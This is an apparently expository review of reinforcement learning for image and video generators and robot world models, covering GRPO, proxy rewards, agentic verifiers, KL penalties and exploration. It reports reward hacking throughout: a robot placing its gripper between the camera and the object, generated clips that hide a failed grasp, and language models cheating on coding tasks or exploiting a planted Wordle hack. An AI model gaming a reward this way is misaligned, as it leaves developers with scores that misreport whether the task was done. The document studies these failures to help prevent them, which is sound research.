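# Agentic verifiers as the reward in reinforcement learning that explores beyond the training distribution

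## Reinforcement learning on generative models, rewards and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward. Generative models, which produce text, images or video, usually first learn to imitate a large body of data. Reinforcement learning then trains them to produce what their developers want, such as correct answers to mathematics problems or videos in which a robot really finishes its task.

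The generative model under training is the policy, and one complete output sampled from it (a video, an answer, a sequence of actions) is a rollout. The range of outputs that the policy has learned from its data to produce, before reinforcement learning, is the training distribution. Exploration means sampling varied rollouts, including ones the model would rarely have produced before. Without it, training could only refine what the model already does. But the program that scores rollouts may misjudge unusual ones, and the algorithm reinforces a bad output with a high score as readily as a good one. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) proposed replacing the fixed scoring program with an AI agent that inspects each output and gathers evidence before giving credit. The paper deals with world models, which predict what will happen after an action or an instruction,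 in this case as video.

### How a generator becomes a policy

The terms of reinforcement learning apply easily to a language model, which writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each choice of token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The reward usually arrives once, after the last token.

Image and video generators take more explaining. Most current ones are diffusion or flow models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. In the flow models that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, train, a clean sample $x_0$ and a noise sample $x_1$ mix in proportions set by a time $t$ between 0 and 1:

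$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

A network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which points from the clean sample $x_0$ to the noise $x_1$. Generation starts from pure noise at $t=1$. At each step, the network predicts a velocity and the sample moves a small distance in the opposite direction, until $t=0$.

Liu and colleagues turn denoising into reinforcement learning by treating each denoising step as an action. The state consists of the prompt, the timestep and the partly denoised sample, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner sample. Li and colleagues do the same for robot video, giving the task reward to the finished video and zero to every earlier step. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to video generation and uses a single reward signal for all the steps. A step that spoiled the robot's grasp therefore gets the same credit or blame as one that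 sharpened the background.

The usual sampler for a flow model is deterministic, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same output, but reinforcement learning needs varied outputs to learn from. Liu and colleagues add fresh noise at every step and correct the velocity so that the overall distribution of samples at each time stays the same. Each step then becomes a draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the training program can compute the probability of that draw, which the update described next requires. They also cut the number of steps from 40 to 10 while collecting training samples, because rough images turned out to be good enough to learn from.

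### One GRPO update

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems. The older algorithm PPO needs a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares several rollouts for the same prompt with one another. One update goes like this:

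1. The current policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question; Li and colleagues sample 16 videos per prompt.
2. The reward function scores them, giving $R_1, \dots, R_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

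4. For each action in each rollout, the algorithm computes a ratio $\rho$: the action's probability under the updated policy, over its probability under the policy that sampled it. It then averages the following quantity over all actions and rollouts:

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

5. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters to increase that average, and the next round starts with new rollouts.

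The clipping in step 4 keeps any one batch from moving the policy too far. Once an action with a positive advantage has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as it was, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective. Similarly, once an action with a negative advantage has become sufficiently less likely, reducing its probability further doesn't increase the objective. The generic loop for flow models in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same steps, except that each rollout starts from a noise sample.

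The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score, so only score differences within the group affect the policy. An error that adds the same amount to every score cancels out, and a group whose scores are all equal provides no learning signal. A false positive gives credit to a failed rollout, and if that rollout then scores higher than others in its group, the policy becomes more likely to fail in the same way.

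Many versions of GRPO also include a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy $\pi_\theta$ moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ (often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning), so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ and $\beta$ sets the price of differing.

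### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Sometimes a simple rule comes close to the goal. For prompts that ask for a certain number of objects, Liu and colleagues ran an object detector on the generated image and set the reward to $1 - |N_{\mathrm{gen}} - N_{\mathrm{ref}}|/N_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $N_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the number of objects found and $N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the number requested. With rules like this for counts, colours and positions, their image model's accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark of such prompts, rose from 63% to 95%. Nobody has a comparable rule for whether the robot in a generated video picked up the cup. Developers fall back on a proxy reward, meaning the score that training uses in place of what they actually want. (The object count is a proxy too, since an ugly picture of four clocks passes it.)

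Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without achieving the intended goal, or while harming it. Suppose the instruction is to pick up a green cube with the right arm and put it down somewhere else. The generated clip is sharp and the arm moves smoothly, but the gripper never touches the cube. A scoring model that responds mainly to picture quality and natural motion will rate the clip highly, and GRPO will make similar clips more common. Li and colleagues include a similar case in the October 2026 version of their paper. Their verifier found no grasp or placement of a green cube, but the clip scored 0.28 out of 1 for plausible motion and picture quality. A gate, a fixed rule that sets the reward to zero when some condition fails, then removed those points.

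OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead fooled its evaluators by placing its manipulator between the camera and the object.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under one reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total under another. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

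$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

So if $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ the true goal, some change of policy increases $J_1$ but decreases $J_2$. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

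The main theorem concerns the set of all policies that choose actions with some probability. Over this set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them is constant, and so useless for training. The theorem applies to generative models, since they choose with probabilities. But hackability means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, and training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy could be safe under limited optimisation, which is the kind used to train video models.

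*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. In a traffic example, average speed is the proxy for commute time, and typical human driving is the base policy. Under either formal definition, a video policy would not be hacking if its clips became prettier while its rate of successful grasps stayed flat, because the true reward did not fall. The working definition used here does count this as hacking, because the score rose without any progress toward the goal.

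*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily 27 existing scoring models confuse appearance with success, using 1,117 videos of real robots. Its contrast sets cover cases where the usual cues mislead, such as motion without its effect or a camera view that misses the decisive moment. The best final scores ranked whole executions well enough to select or filter data, but none of the 27 models signalled when the decisive view was missing. Generated videos, unlike these real recordings, can also show objects that melt or jump. Liang and colleagues add that the accuracy a reward model needs depends on its use. Picking the best of several videos requires only ranking them correctly, but training a policy on the scores requires more, because the policy changes in response to them.

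### Three kinds of distribution shift

A verifier is any program or model that determines whether a rollout should be rewarded. Its developers build and test it on one set of rollouts, and it may do worse on rollouts that differ from those. All such differences are called "distribution shift", but three kinds have distinct consequences.

The most familiar kind of shift comes from new tasks or environments. A verifier tested on table-top grasping may be used on laundry folding, in an unfamiliar kitchen or with a different camera angle. The tasks can also stay the same while the outputs come from a different model with its own characteristic flaws. For example, one video generator may blur fingers while another makes objects slide. In optimisation-driven shift, training against the verifier itself changes the policy's outputs.

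Optimisation-driven shift differs from the other kinds because training against a verifier selects for high scores, deserved or not. An unfamiliar kitchen may be hard to judge, but it was not selected for being misjudged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a high proxy reward usually goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. A verifier could therefore do well on new tasks and on another model's videos and still fail during training.

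*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formalizes the problem. A reward model fitted to unlimited human judgements of the initial policy's outputs is the best available approximation to human judgement on those outputs. Once the policy changes, the same reward model is generally no longer the best approximation on the new outputs, so the training updates computed from it point in a slightly wrong direction. Even unlimited training may not reach the best policy. The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly, which is hard to dispute for a judgement as messy as whether a video looks right.

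A rising reward curve alone cannot show whether a policy is improving or hacking its reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends that developers watch for outputs with unusually high reward but weak independent support, and test the trained policy with something other than the reward model used to train it.

### What "active" checking can mean

A passive verifier scores a fixed record of the rollout without gathering more evidence. An agentic verifier chooses what to check, uses tools or acts in the environment to get evidence, and gives a verdict. However, people use "active" to describe several different activities, which can uncover different things.

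The mildest form is re-examining a fixed recording. If a sample of frames doesn't show whether the gripper closed on the cube, the verifier can retrieve the frames in between or an enlarged crop. It may also run tools or code on the recording, for example to track points from frame to frame and measure whether the cube moved. For a written answer, it may run a script that redoes the arithmetic. The verifier of Li and colleagues both re-examines frames and runs tools on video.

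A verifier can also act in the environment that the rollout left behind, which can produce evidence that was never in the recording. After a computer agent reports that it has saved a spreadsheet, for example, the verifier can open the folder, load the file and read the cells. Re-examining the recording or applying tools to it cannot add such evidence, so if the arm hid the cube at the moment that mattered, a closer look will not reveal it. A generated video has no environment behind it, so a verifier for world models has only the clip and whatever its tools can extract from it.

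### The claim that exploration and verification must grow together

Li and colleagues released their paper in June 2026 and revised it heavily in October. The October version argues that earlier methods tend to keep rollouts close to the training distribution. This limits reward hacking, but it also limits the variety of behaviour a model can discover, and a robot world model needs to discover several ways the same scene might unfold. Li and colleagues blame the lack of a verifier reliable enough to support exploration, rather than exploration itself, and conclude that "exploration and verification must scale in tandem". The paper introduces an agent that verifies robot videos and, for exploration, a sampling method called DynDiff-GRPO that puts more of the randomness into the moving regions of a scene.

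The claim raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether wider exploration causes more reward hacking. An experiment could test this by keeping the reward fixed, varying how widely the policy samples, and counting false positives with an independent check. Most of the extra rollouts might fail so plainly that even a passive verifier rejects them. The second question is whether an agentic verifier prevents the hacking. Testing this requires comparing verifiers with the policy and the exploration held fixed, over a run long enough for optimisation-driven shift to set in, since the agent is itself built from models with blind spots. Li and colleagues list matched online reinforcement learning trials and independent human evaluation among the remaining work.

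## Why wider exploration finds more errors in the reward

Wider exploration leads to reward hacking only if the policy produces an output that the reward overrates and training then makes such outputs more common. An invented example shows what each step depends on.

Suppose a video model is told to move a cup to a tray. Its attempts that show real but incomplete progress all score 0.5. Because of one flaw in the scoring model, a clip scores 0.9 when the robot's arm hides the cup at the moment of the grasp, even though the cup never moves.

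### How often training meets the flaw

If a fraction $p$ of all rollouts have the flaw, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

If 0.1% of the policy's clips hide the cup, then 1.6% of groups contain such a clip, at the group size of 16 that Li and colleagues use. Now suppose that a wider sampler, which adds more noise during denoising, raises the share of flawed clips to 2%. Then 28% of groups contain one. (The 2% is an assumption made for the example.)

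Take a group with 15 honest clips and one flawed clip. The mean score is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.097, so GRPO gives the flawed clip an advantage of

$$\frac{0.9-0.525}{0.097}\approx 3.9,$$

while each honest clip gets −0.26. Li and colleagues clip advantages at 2.5. Even then, the push towards hiding the cup is almost ten times as strong as the push away from any one honest clip.

The size of the scoring error hardly matters here, because GRPO divides by the group's own standard deviation. If 15 clips tie at 0.5, the remaining clip gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, whether it scored 0.9 or 0.51. Real scores vary more than this, and if the honest scores averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a flawed clip that scored 0.9 would get an advantage of 2.7. But *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models often do give similar images nearly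 equal scores, and that leaving out the division reduced hacking.

A verifier that detects the missing evidence and scores the flawed clip 0 reverses the update, making hiding the cup less likely. The flawed clip's advantage becomes −3.9, or −2.5 after clipping, and each honest clip gets +0.26. With this verifier, the wider sampler helps because it raises the share of groups containing a correction from 1.6% to 28%. The arithmetic therefore supports Li and colleagues' view that exploration and verification belong together, since more exploration increases both the harm from a bad verifier and the benefit of a good one.

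A narrow sampler mostly delays finding the flaw. Even if only 0.1% of clips have it, the chance that at least one appears in 100 groups of 16 is about 80%, and each time training reinforces the flaw, it becomes more likely to appear again. The advantage of each flawed clip shrinks as the flaw spreads, from 2.6 when two clips in the group have it to 1 when eight do, but it stays positive until all 16 have it. The scores are then equal, which gives GRPO no signal, so the policy keeps producing the flaw.

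### How common a KL penalty lets the flaw become

A KL penalty acts at a later stage. It limits how common an output can become once training has begun to reinforce it. When the reference model is fixed, the best policy under the penalty has an exact form. Let $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ be the probability that the reference model produces output $x$, and let $R(x)$ be the reward. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[R(x)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*),$$

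where

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at $p=p^*$.

He and colleagues rewrite this as a ratio between two outputs. Training multiplies the reference model's odds between them by $\exp(\Delta R/\beta)$, where $\Delta R$ is the difference in their scores. In the cup example, the difference is 0.4 and the starting odds are 0.001 to 0.999. The table shows where training ends up for several values of $\beta$, assuming the honest clips are really worth 0.5 and the hidden-cup clips nothing.

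| $\beta$ | Flawed clips at the optimum | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 0.03 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Flawed clips increase abruptly, from a minor problem at $\beta=0.1$ to most of the output at $\beta=0.05$. The value of $\beta$ at which this jump occurs depends on the size of the scoring error and on how often the reference model makes flawed clips, and developers usually know neither in advance.

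The formula describes the end of a run long enough to find every output the reference model can produce, so it leaves out the effect of the sampler. In a real run, the sampler determines which errors the policy encounters, and the penalty determines how far the policy can shift toward them. A policy that samples widely under a strong penalty may encounter the hidden-cup flaw constantly and still end up showing it in fewer than 1% of clips. If the policy samples narrowly under a weak penalty, it may finish the run without encountering the flaw, or it may encounter it once and collapse into it.

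The penalty is also the same whether or not a score is deserved. Even if the rare clips that score 0.9 show a new grip that really works, the optimal policy with $\beta=0.2$ would use that grip only 0.7% of the time.

All of this assumes a fixed reference model. Li and colleagues instead measure the distance from the recent version of the policy that generated the current rollouts. This saves memory, but the reference then moves with the policy, so the penalty slows the policy down without limiting how far it can eventually go. If training reached its optimum before each move, a penalty of 0.2 would multiply the odds of the flaw by 7.4 every time. After four rounds, 75% of clips would hide the cup, the same share as under a fixed reference with $\beta=0.05$.

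### Experiments with and without a penalty

The best-known measurements come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Adding a KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early, and it did not improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting policy.

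More recently, *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained an image generator on the rule-based GenEval reward, once without a KL penalty and once with $\beta=0.01$. The two learning curves looked alike, and after 3,300 steps both models scored 0.93, up from about 0.61 before training.

Wan and colleagues compared the models on rewards that neither had trained on. They generated images for DrawBench, a separate set of prompts, and scored them with other models that predict image quality or human preference. The penalty significantly improved most of these scores.

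The model trained without a penalty still beat the untrained model on five of the six DrawBench measures and scored slightly lower on the sixth, which measures visual appeal. So leaving out the penalty limited the model's improvement more than it damaged the model. However, the experiment compares single training runs, and the scores used as a check come from learned models that may miss the same flaws. GenEval's rules are harder to hack than a model that judges whether a robot has grasped something, so the same penalty might matter more for robot video.

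The penalty did not prevent real learning either. In a separate run with $\beta=0.01$, Wan and colleagues trained on prompts about 60 kinds of object, and the score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.56 to 0.77. But the model trained on GenEval with the penalty did not improve on a benchmark with longer and more complex prompts, where it scored 77.86, against 77.95 before training.

Other work suggests that good results don't require a KL penalty. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari et al., 2026) trains an image generator on only a few of its denoising steps at first and adds more in stages. During sampling, it also copies promising partly denoised images and drops poor ones. The reward is CLIPScore, which uses a model called CLIP to measure how well an image matches its prompt. CLIPScore has flaws much like the one in the cup example. For the prompt "chicken playing chess", it may give a high score to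 a picture of cooked chicken near a chessboard.

In a blind comparison, 40 people chose iADD's images more often than those from two earlier reinforcement learning methods. Neupane and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to iADD reduced reward hacking but worsened overall performance. They don't show the two versions side by side on the same test, so the size of the difference is unclear. CLIP supplies both the reward and their main measure of diversity, so the human comparison is more informative than either.

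Their experiment with furniture layouts is more informative because it includes a check that doesn't involve CLIP. They rewarded a model for placing a TV stand in front of a bed and separately counted collisions between pieces of furniture, which the reward ignored. Before training, about 54% of objects collided with something. At the same reward level, the figure was 59% for iADD and 63–64% for the two earlier methods. All three methods therefore made the layouts worse in a way the reward didn't measure, though iADD did so least. iADD also has its own form of restraint, since it leaves most denoising steps untouched early in training. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against the need for a KL penalty than against the need for restraint in general.

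### Evidence on exploration by itself

None of these experiments isolates the effect of exploration, and no published study seems to vary only how widely a policy samples and then count false positives. Li and colleagues change only the rollout strategy in one comparison, but they measure scores on a video benchmark and don't count clips that earned undeserved credit.

*SimHack* (2026) presents a tool for predicting when hacking will become detectable in a training run. It tests the tool by changing one setting at a time, including the number of rollouts, and the predictions tracked the resulting shifts in when hacking began. This comes close to testing wider exploration, but sampling more rollouts is different from sampling more unusual ones, because it increases $G$ in the formula above without changing $p$.

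There is better evidence that a policy does not learn to exploit a flaw it almost never samples. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used GRPO, without a KL penalty, to train a language model on problems that another language model graded. In one control run, the policy had not been seeded with any exploits, and the judge was a positive control, expected to be exploitable. Over 300 training steps, only 5 of the policy's 76,800 answers were known types of exploit, so at most 5 of its 9,600 groups contained one. The paper counts an exploit as taking hold only if its rate rises by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations, and none did. The judge's weakness did no measurable harm because the policy so rarely sampled answers that exploited it. Wider sampling might have changed that, but the experiment did not test it.

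*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows something similar without any training. Language models played ten games of Wordle in a row, keeping a memory between games, in an environment with a planted hack. They often needed several games, with wins and losses, to discover the hack. After using it once, a model almost always used it again. The models learned from the record of earlier games instead of through parameter updates, so the result supports the general pattern but is weak evidence of how large the effect is in reinforcement learning.

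### Four failure patterns in robot videos

Li and colleagues' own evidence for reward hacking comes from an experiment with two passive verifiers built for general video. VideoAlign learned from human comparisons of visual quality, motion quality and match with the text. UnifiedReward-Flex writes its own criteria for each case and then scores the video. In the October version of their paper, Li and colleagues train robot world models against these two with the DanceGRPO method and then inspect the rollouts. They report four recurring failures:

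- **Occlusion:** blur, shadows or objects in the way conceal physical defects.
- **Little motion:** the robot stays still or makes trivial movements, which avoids visible mistakes.
- **Simplified background:** the scene loses detail that would be hard to generate.
- **Impossible physics:** the clip roughly matches the prompt but breaks physical laws.

Each of these would be a natural way to fool a model that judges videos by their appearance. The paper gives one example of each, with a score it calls deceptively high. The appendix lists the clips' other scores.

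| Failure | Task in the prompt | Score presented as high | Other scores for the same clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Separate two cans on a tray | Visual quality 0.79 of 1 | Motion 0.56, text match 0.35 |
| Little motion | Grasp a sofa cushion | Text match 2.76 of 5 | Physics 3.47, style 2.71 |
| Simplified background | Move a green object to a tray | Visual quality 0.80 of 1 | Motion 0.38, text match 0.76 |
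| Impossible physics | Open a cardboard tissue box | Physics 3 of 5 | Text match 1, style 2 |

The full scores make the evidence look weaker. UnifiedReward-Flex gave the tissue-box clip the lowest possible score for matching its prompt, so it did not rate the clip a success, though 3 out of 5 for physics is high if the motion was impossible. The cushion clip's 2.76 is below the middle of a scale from 1 to 5, and its prompt asks for very little movement, with the left arm already holding the cushion and making "slight adjustments" while the right arm stays still. VideoAlign's 0.79 for the two cans measures visual quality, and its text-match score was only 0.35. The green object is the most convincing case, because VideoAlign gave it high scores for both visual quality and text match.

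In GRPO, even a clip that scores 0.79 gets a negative advantage if most of the other clips for its prompt score 0.85. Li and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a hacking policy gets more proxy reward than one that does the task. However, their examples don't include scores for successful clips on the same prompts, so readers can't tell whether training favoured these failures or discouraged them.

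During training, the rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range and video quality hardly improved, whereas in the cup example a policy that exploits its reward raises the average proxy score from 0.50 to 0.80. The failures may have been present before training, and the two scoring models may have given too weak or too noisy a signal to change the policy much. The experiment is good evidence that general video scorers can overrate failed robot clips in some respects, but only weak evidence that optimisation drove the policy towards those failures. Since the experiment did not vary the sampler, it also can't show that wider exploration would have made them worse.

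### Improvements that a narrow sampler misses

Exploration also finds outputs that deserve their high scores. He et al. trained an image model to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model managed 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 28% after training with no KL penalty and 27% with a penalty of 0.01, but only 9% with a penalty of 0.04, which blocked most of a real gain in skill.

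A policy that explores too little can also get stuck on a flaw it has already found. *SAGE* (2025) trained a language model to rewrite search queries to get better results from a search engine. The search engine was already good, so the model could earn a high reward by copying the original query, and it soon did little else. The remedy included a penalty for exact copies, to make the model try other rewrites. The remedy changed the reward as well as exploration, so it doesn't show that variety alone would have helped.

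A similar claim about images has the same problem. *PAST* (2026) reports less reward hacking, based on example images, after adding rewards for exploration during an image generator's intermediate denoising steps. The method changes what training rewards as well as how widely the model explores.

Random sampling can even reduce hacking in a policy that has already learned to hack. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a language model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks cheated 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely next token, but 85.0% of the time when it sampled from its full probability distribution. These tests took place after training, so they don't show how more random sampling during training would have affected cheating.

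*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested exploration during training as a remedy for reward hacking. Its agents acted in small grid worlds and settled on strategies that exploited the reward. Prompting them to explore delayed this but didn't prevent it. The paper also tested an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices of token random. Small bonuses had no useful effect and larger ones destabilised training. According to the paper, the agents needed to commit to a different course of action over many steps, but the bonus only varied individual tokens. Video models may face the same difficulty, since more noise at every denoising step could produce sixteen clips with different textures and the same failed grasp.

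## How training methods widen or restrain exploration

A training method can affect exploration by changing the noise that makes rollouts differ or by limiting how far the policy moves in response to their scores. Most methods for image and video models do some of both.

### Where the randomness comes from

With a flow model's ordinary sampler, all the variety comes from the starting noise. Flow-GRPO also adds fresh noise at every denoising step, and Liu and colleagues found that training became much less efficient when they reduced the fresh noise. This noise has to replace some of the old noise, or the sample would not get cleaner on schedule.

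From the partly denoised sample $x_t$ and the predicted velocity $v$, the sampler can estimate the clean sample and the noise mixed into it:

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v.$$

A deterministic step mixes these two again, in the proportions that belong to the next, slightly smaller time $s$:

$$x_s = (1-s)\,\hat{x}_0 + s\,\hat{x}_1.$$

Flow-GRPO takes away part of the estimated noise and adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $a$:

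$$x_s = (1-s)\,\hat{x}_0 + \Big(s - \frac{a^2}{2t}\Big)\hat{x}_1 + a\,\epsilon.$$

This compact form follows *Neighbor GRPO* (2025), which proposes a way to train flow models without the extra noise. The two changes balance when the steps are very small, but not with the ten or so steps that training uses. For example, after the step from $t=0.2$ to $s=0.1$, the sample should contain noise of size 0.1. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule at an illustrative strength of 0.7, the fresh noise alone has size 0.11, and the remaining old noise brings the total to 0.13, about 30% too much. If the step were a tenth as long, the excess would be only 0.1%.

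The leftover noise shows up as grain in the finished image, and the reward model then scores the grain along with the picture. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, fix this by requiring that the clean sample and the total noise always have the sizes that the schedule prescribes. Their method, CPS, uses the step

$$x_s = (1-s)\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{s^2-a^2}\;\hat{x}_1 + a\,\epsilon.$$

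The squares of independent noise levels add, so the total noise level is exactly $s$ for any $a$. If $s=0.1$ and the fresh noise is 0.06, for example, the old noise is 0.08. The sampler is deterministic at $a=0$, and raising $a$ increases the share of fresh noise until all the noise is new at $a=s$.

Neither sampler is meant to produce unusual outputs. Flow-GRPO's conversion keeps the overall distribution of samples the same, so apart from numerical error, a noisier sampler produces strange videos no more often than a deterministic one. The cup example assumed that a wider sampler raised the share of flawed clips from 0.1% to 2%. In an ideal sampler, noise alone would not cause that increase. It would have to come from coarse steps, network errors, or earlier policy updates.

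The added noise mainly makes the rollouts in a group differ. This matters most in methods such as DanceGRPO that start every rollout in a group from the same initial noise, because the added noise is then the only source of variety. Training then shifts the distribution by reinforcing the variants that score well.

### Limits on how far the policy moves

The most common restraint is a KL penalty for diverging from a fixed copy of the original model, and its main drawback is slower learning. Experiments by He and colleagues measured this slowdown with DiffusionNFT, an alternative to GRPO that doesn't need the probabilities of individual denoising steps. After 400 training steps, the image model scored 0.94 on GenEval without a penalty but only 0.72 with a penalty weight of $\beta=0.04$. With the penalty, it needed 1,200 steps to reach 0.90.

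The original model scored 9.70 on HPSv3, a model that predicts human preferences between images. The score fell to 5.66 in the run without a penalty and rose to 10.04 in the slower, longer run with one. In both runs, the images became much less varied.

GRPO has a second restraint built in, the clipping of the probability ratio $\rho$. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that in flow models it fails on the side that matters most for reward hacking. For a denoising step with fresh noise of size $a$, the ratio satisfies

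$$\log\rho = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2a^2} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{a},$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the means of the old and new policies. The second term averages zero, but the first is never positive, so the typical ratio falls below 1. Steps with a positive advantage therefore rarely reach the upper limit of $1+\varepsilon$, where clipping would stop the policy from favouring them further. When Wang and colleagues counted clipped updates in Flow-GRPO, none came from ratios above the upper limit. Many came from ratios below the lower limit, all at the final denoising step.

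GRPO-Guard removes the first term and multiplies the rest by $a$, which centres the log-ratio on zero and makes its spread similar at every step. It also reweights the steps, because the gradients in Flow-GRPO were about 20 times larger at some steps than at others. The correction reduced this difference to about 2.5 times.

Wang and colleagues then compared image quality between runs with nearly equal proxy scores. They averaged three learned measures of quality, scaled so that the original model scores 1. For a model trained to render text, the average was 0.88 with Flow-GRPO and 0.99 with the correction. For a model trained on GenEval, it was 0.84 with Flow-GRPO and 0.89 with the correction, so most of the loss in quality remained. People comparing 100 pairs of images for each task also preferred the corrected model's images.

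In a third task, Wang and colleagues trained on PickScore, another predictor of human preference. The average quality score rose to 1.16 even under plain Flow-GRPO, but the pictures showed distorted bodies and nearly the same face for every random seed. Learned quality scores can therefore rise along with the proxy reward while the images get obviously worse.

Even when clipping works perfectly, it only limits how much the policy can gain from one batch. A video that hides the cup still gets an undeserved advantage in the next batch. Wang and colleagues say their method cannot remove hacking caused by flaws in the reward model.

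A trust region has the same limitation. It keeps each update close to the current policy, where the rollouts just collected are still a good guide, but many small updates in the same direction can still carry the policy far from where it began. This takes longer, which gives the developers more time to notice. Li and colleagues give the example of SAGE-GRPO, Mingzhe Zheng and colleagues' method for video generation, which is unrelated to the SAGE method for search queries.

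Data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL) anchors the policy to real data instead of a reference model. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes it as adding the penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of the training data. The usual penalty puts the policy first and the reference second, so it is high when the policy often produces outputs that the reference rarely would. DDRL's penalty is high when the policy stops producing outputs that are common in the data.

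The difference is large for rare outputs. Suppose the share of hidden-cup clips has grown from 0.1% to 75%, everything else has shrunk in proportion, and the reference model matches the data. The usual divergence is then 4.6, and DDRL's is 1.4. If these clips had started out a thousand times rarer, the usual divergence would be 9.8, but DDRL's would still be 1.4. Data anchoring therefore leaves much more room for new behaviour, including new hacks, provided that the old behaviour survives. It also requires suitable real data throughout training.

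### GARDO's selective penalty

GARDO (He et al.) is the most developed attempt to allow wide exploration without building a better verifier. It starts from the observation that only outputs with undeserved scores need a penalty. Since nobody knows which scores are undeserved, it looks for outputs that the proxy reward rates much higher than other reward models do.

For each image $x_i$ in a batch, let $w$ be the fraction of the batch that it outscores under a given reward. With the proxy $\tilde{R}$ and $K$ auxiliary models $\hat{R}_k$, the uncertainty of its score is

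$$U(x_i) = w\big(\tilde{R}(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w\big(\hat{R}_k(x_i)\big).$$

He et al. use two small auxiliary models, Aesthetic, which rates visual appeal, and ImageReward, which predicts human preference. Suppose an image outscores 90% of its batch on legible text but only 20% on Aesthetic and 30% on ImageReward. The two auxiliary results average 0.25, so the image's uncertainty is $0.9-0.25=0.65$. An image that outscores 90% of the batch on all three has an uncertainty of zero.

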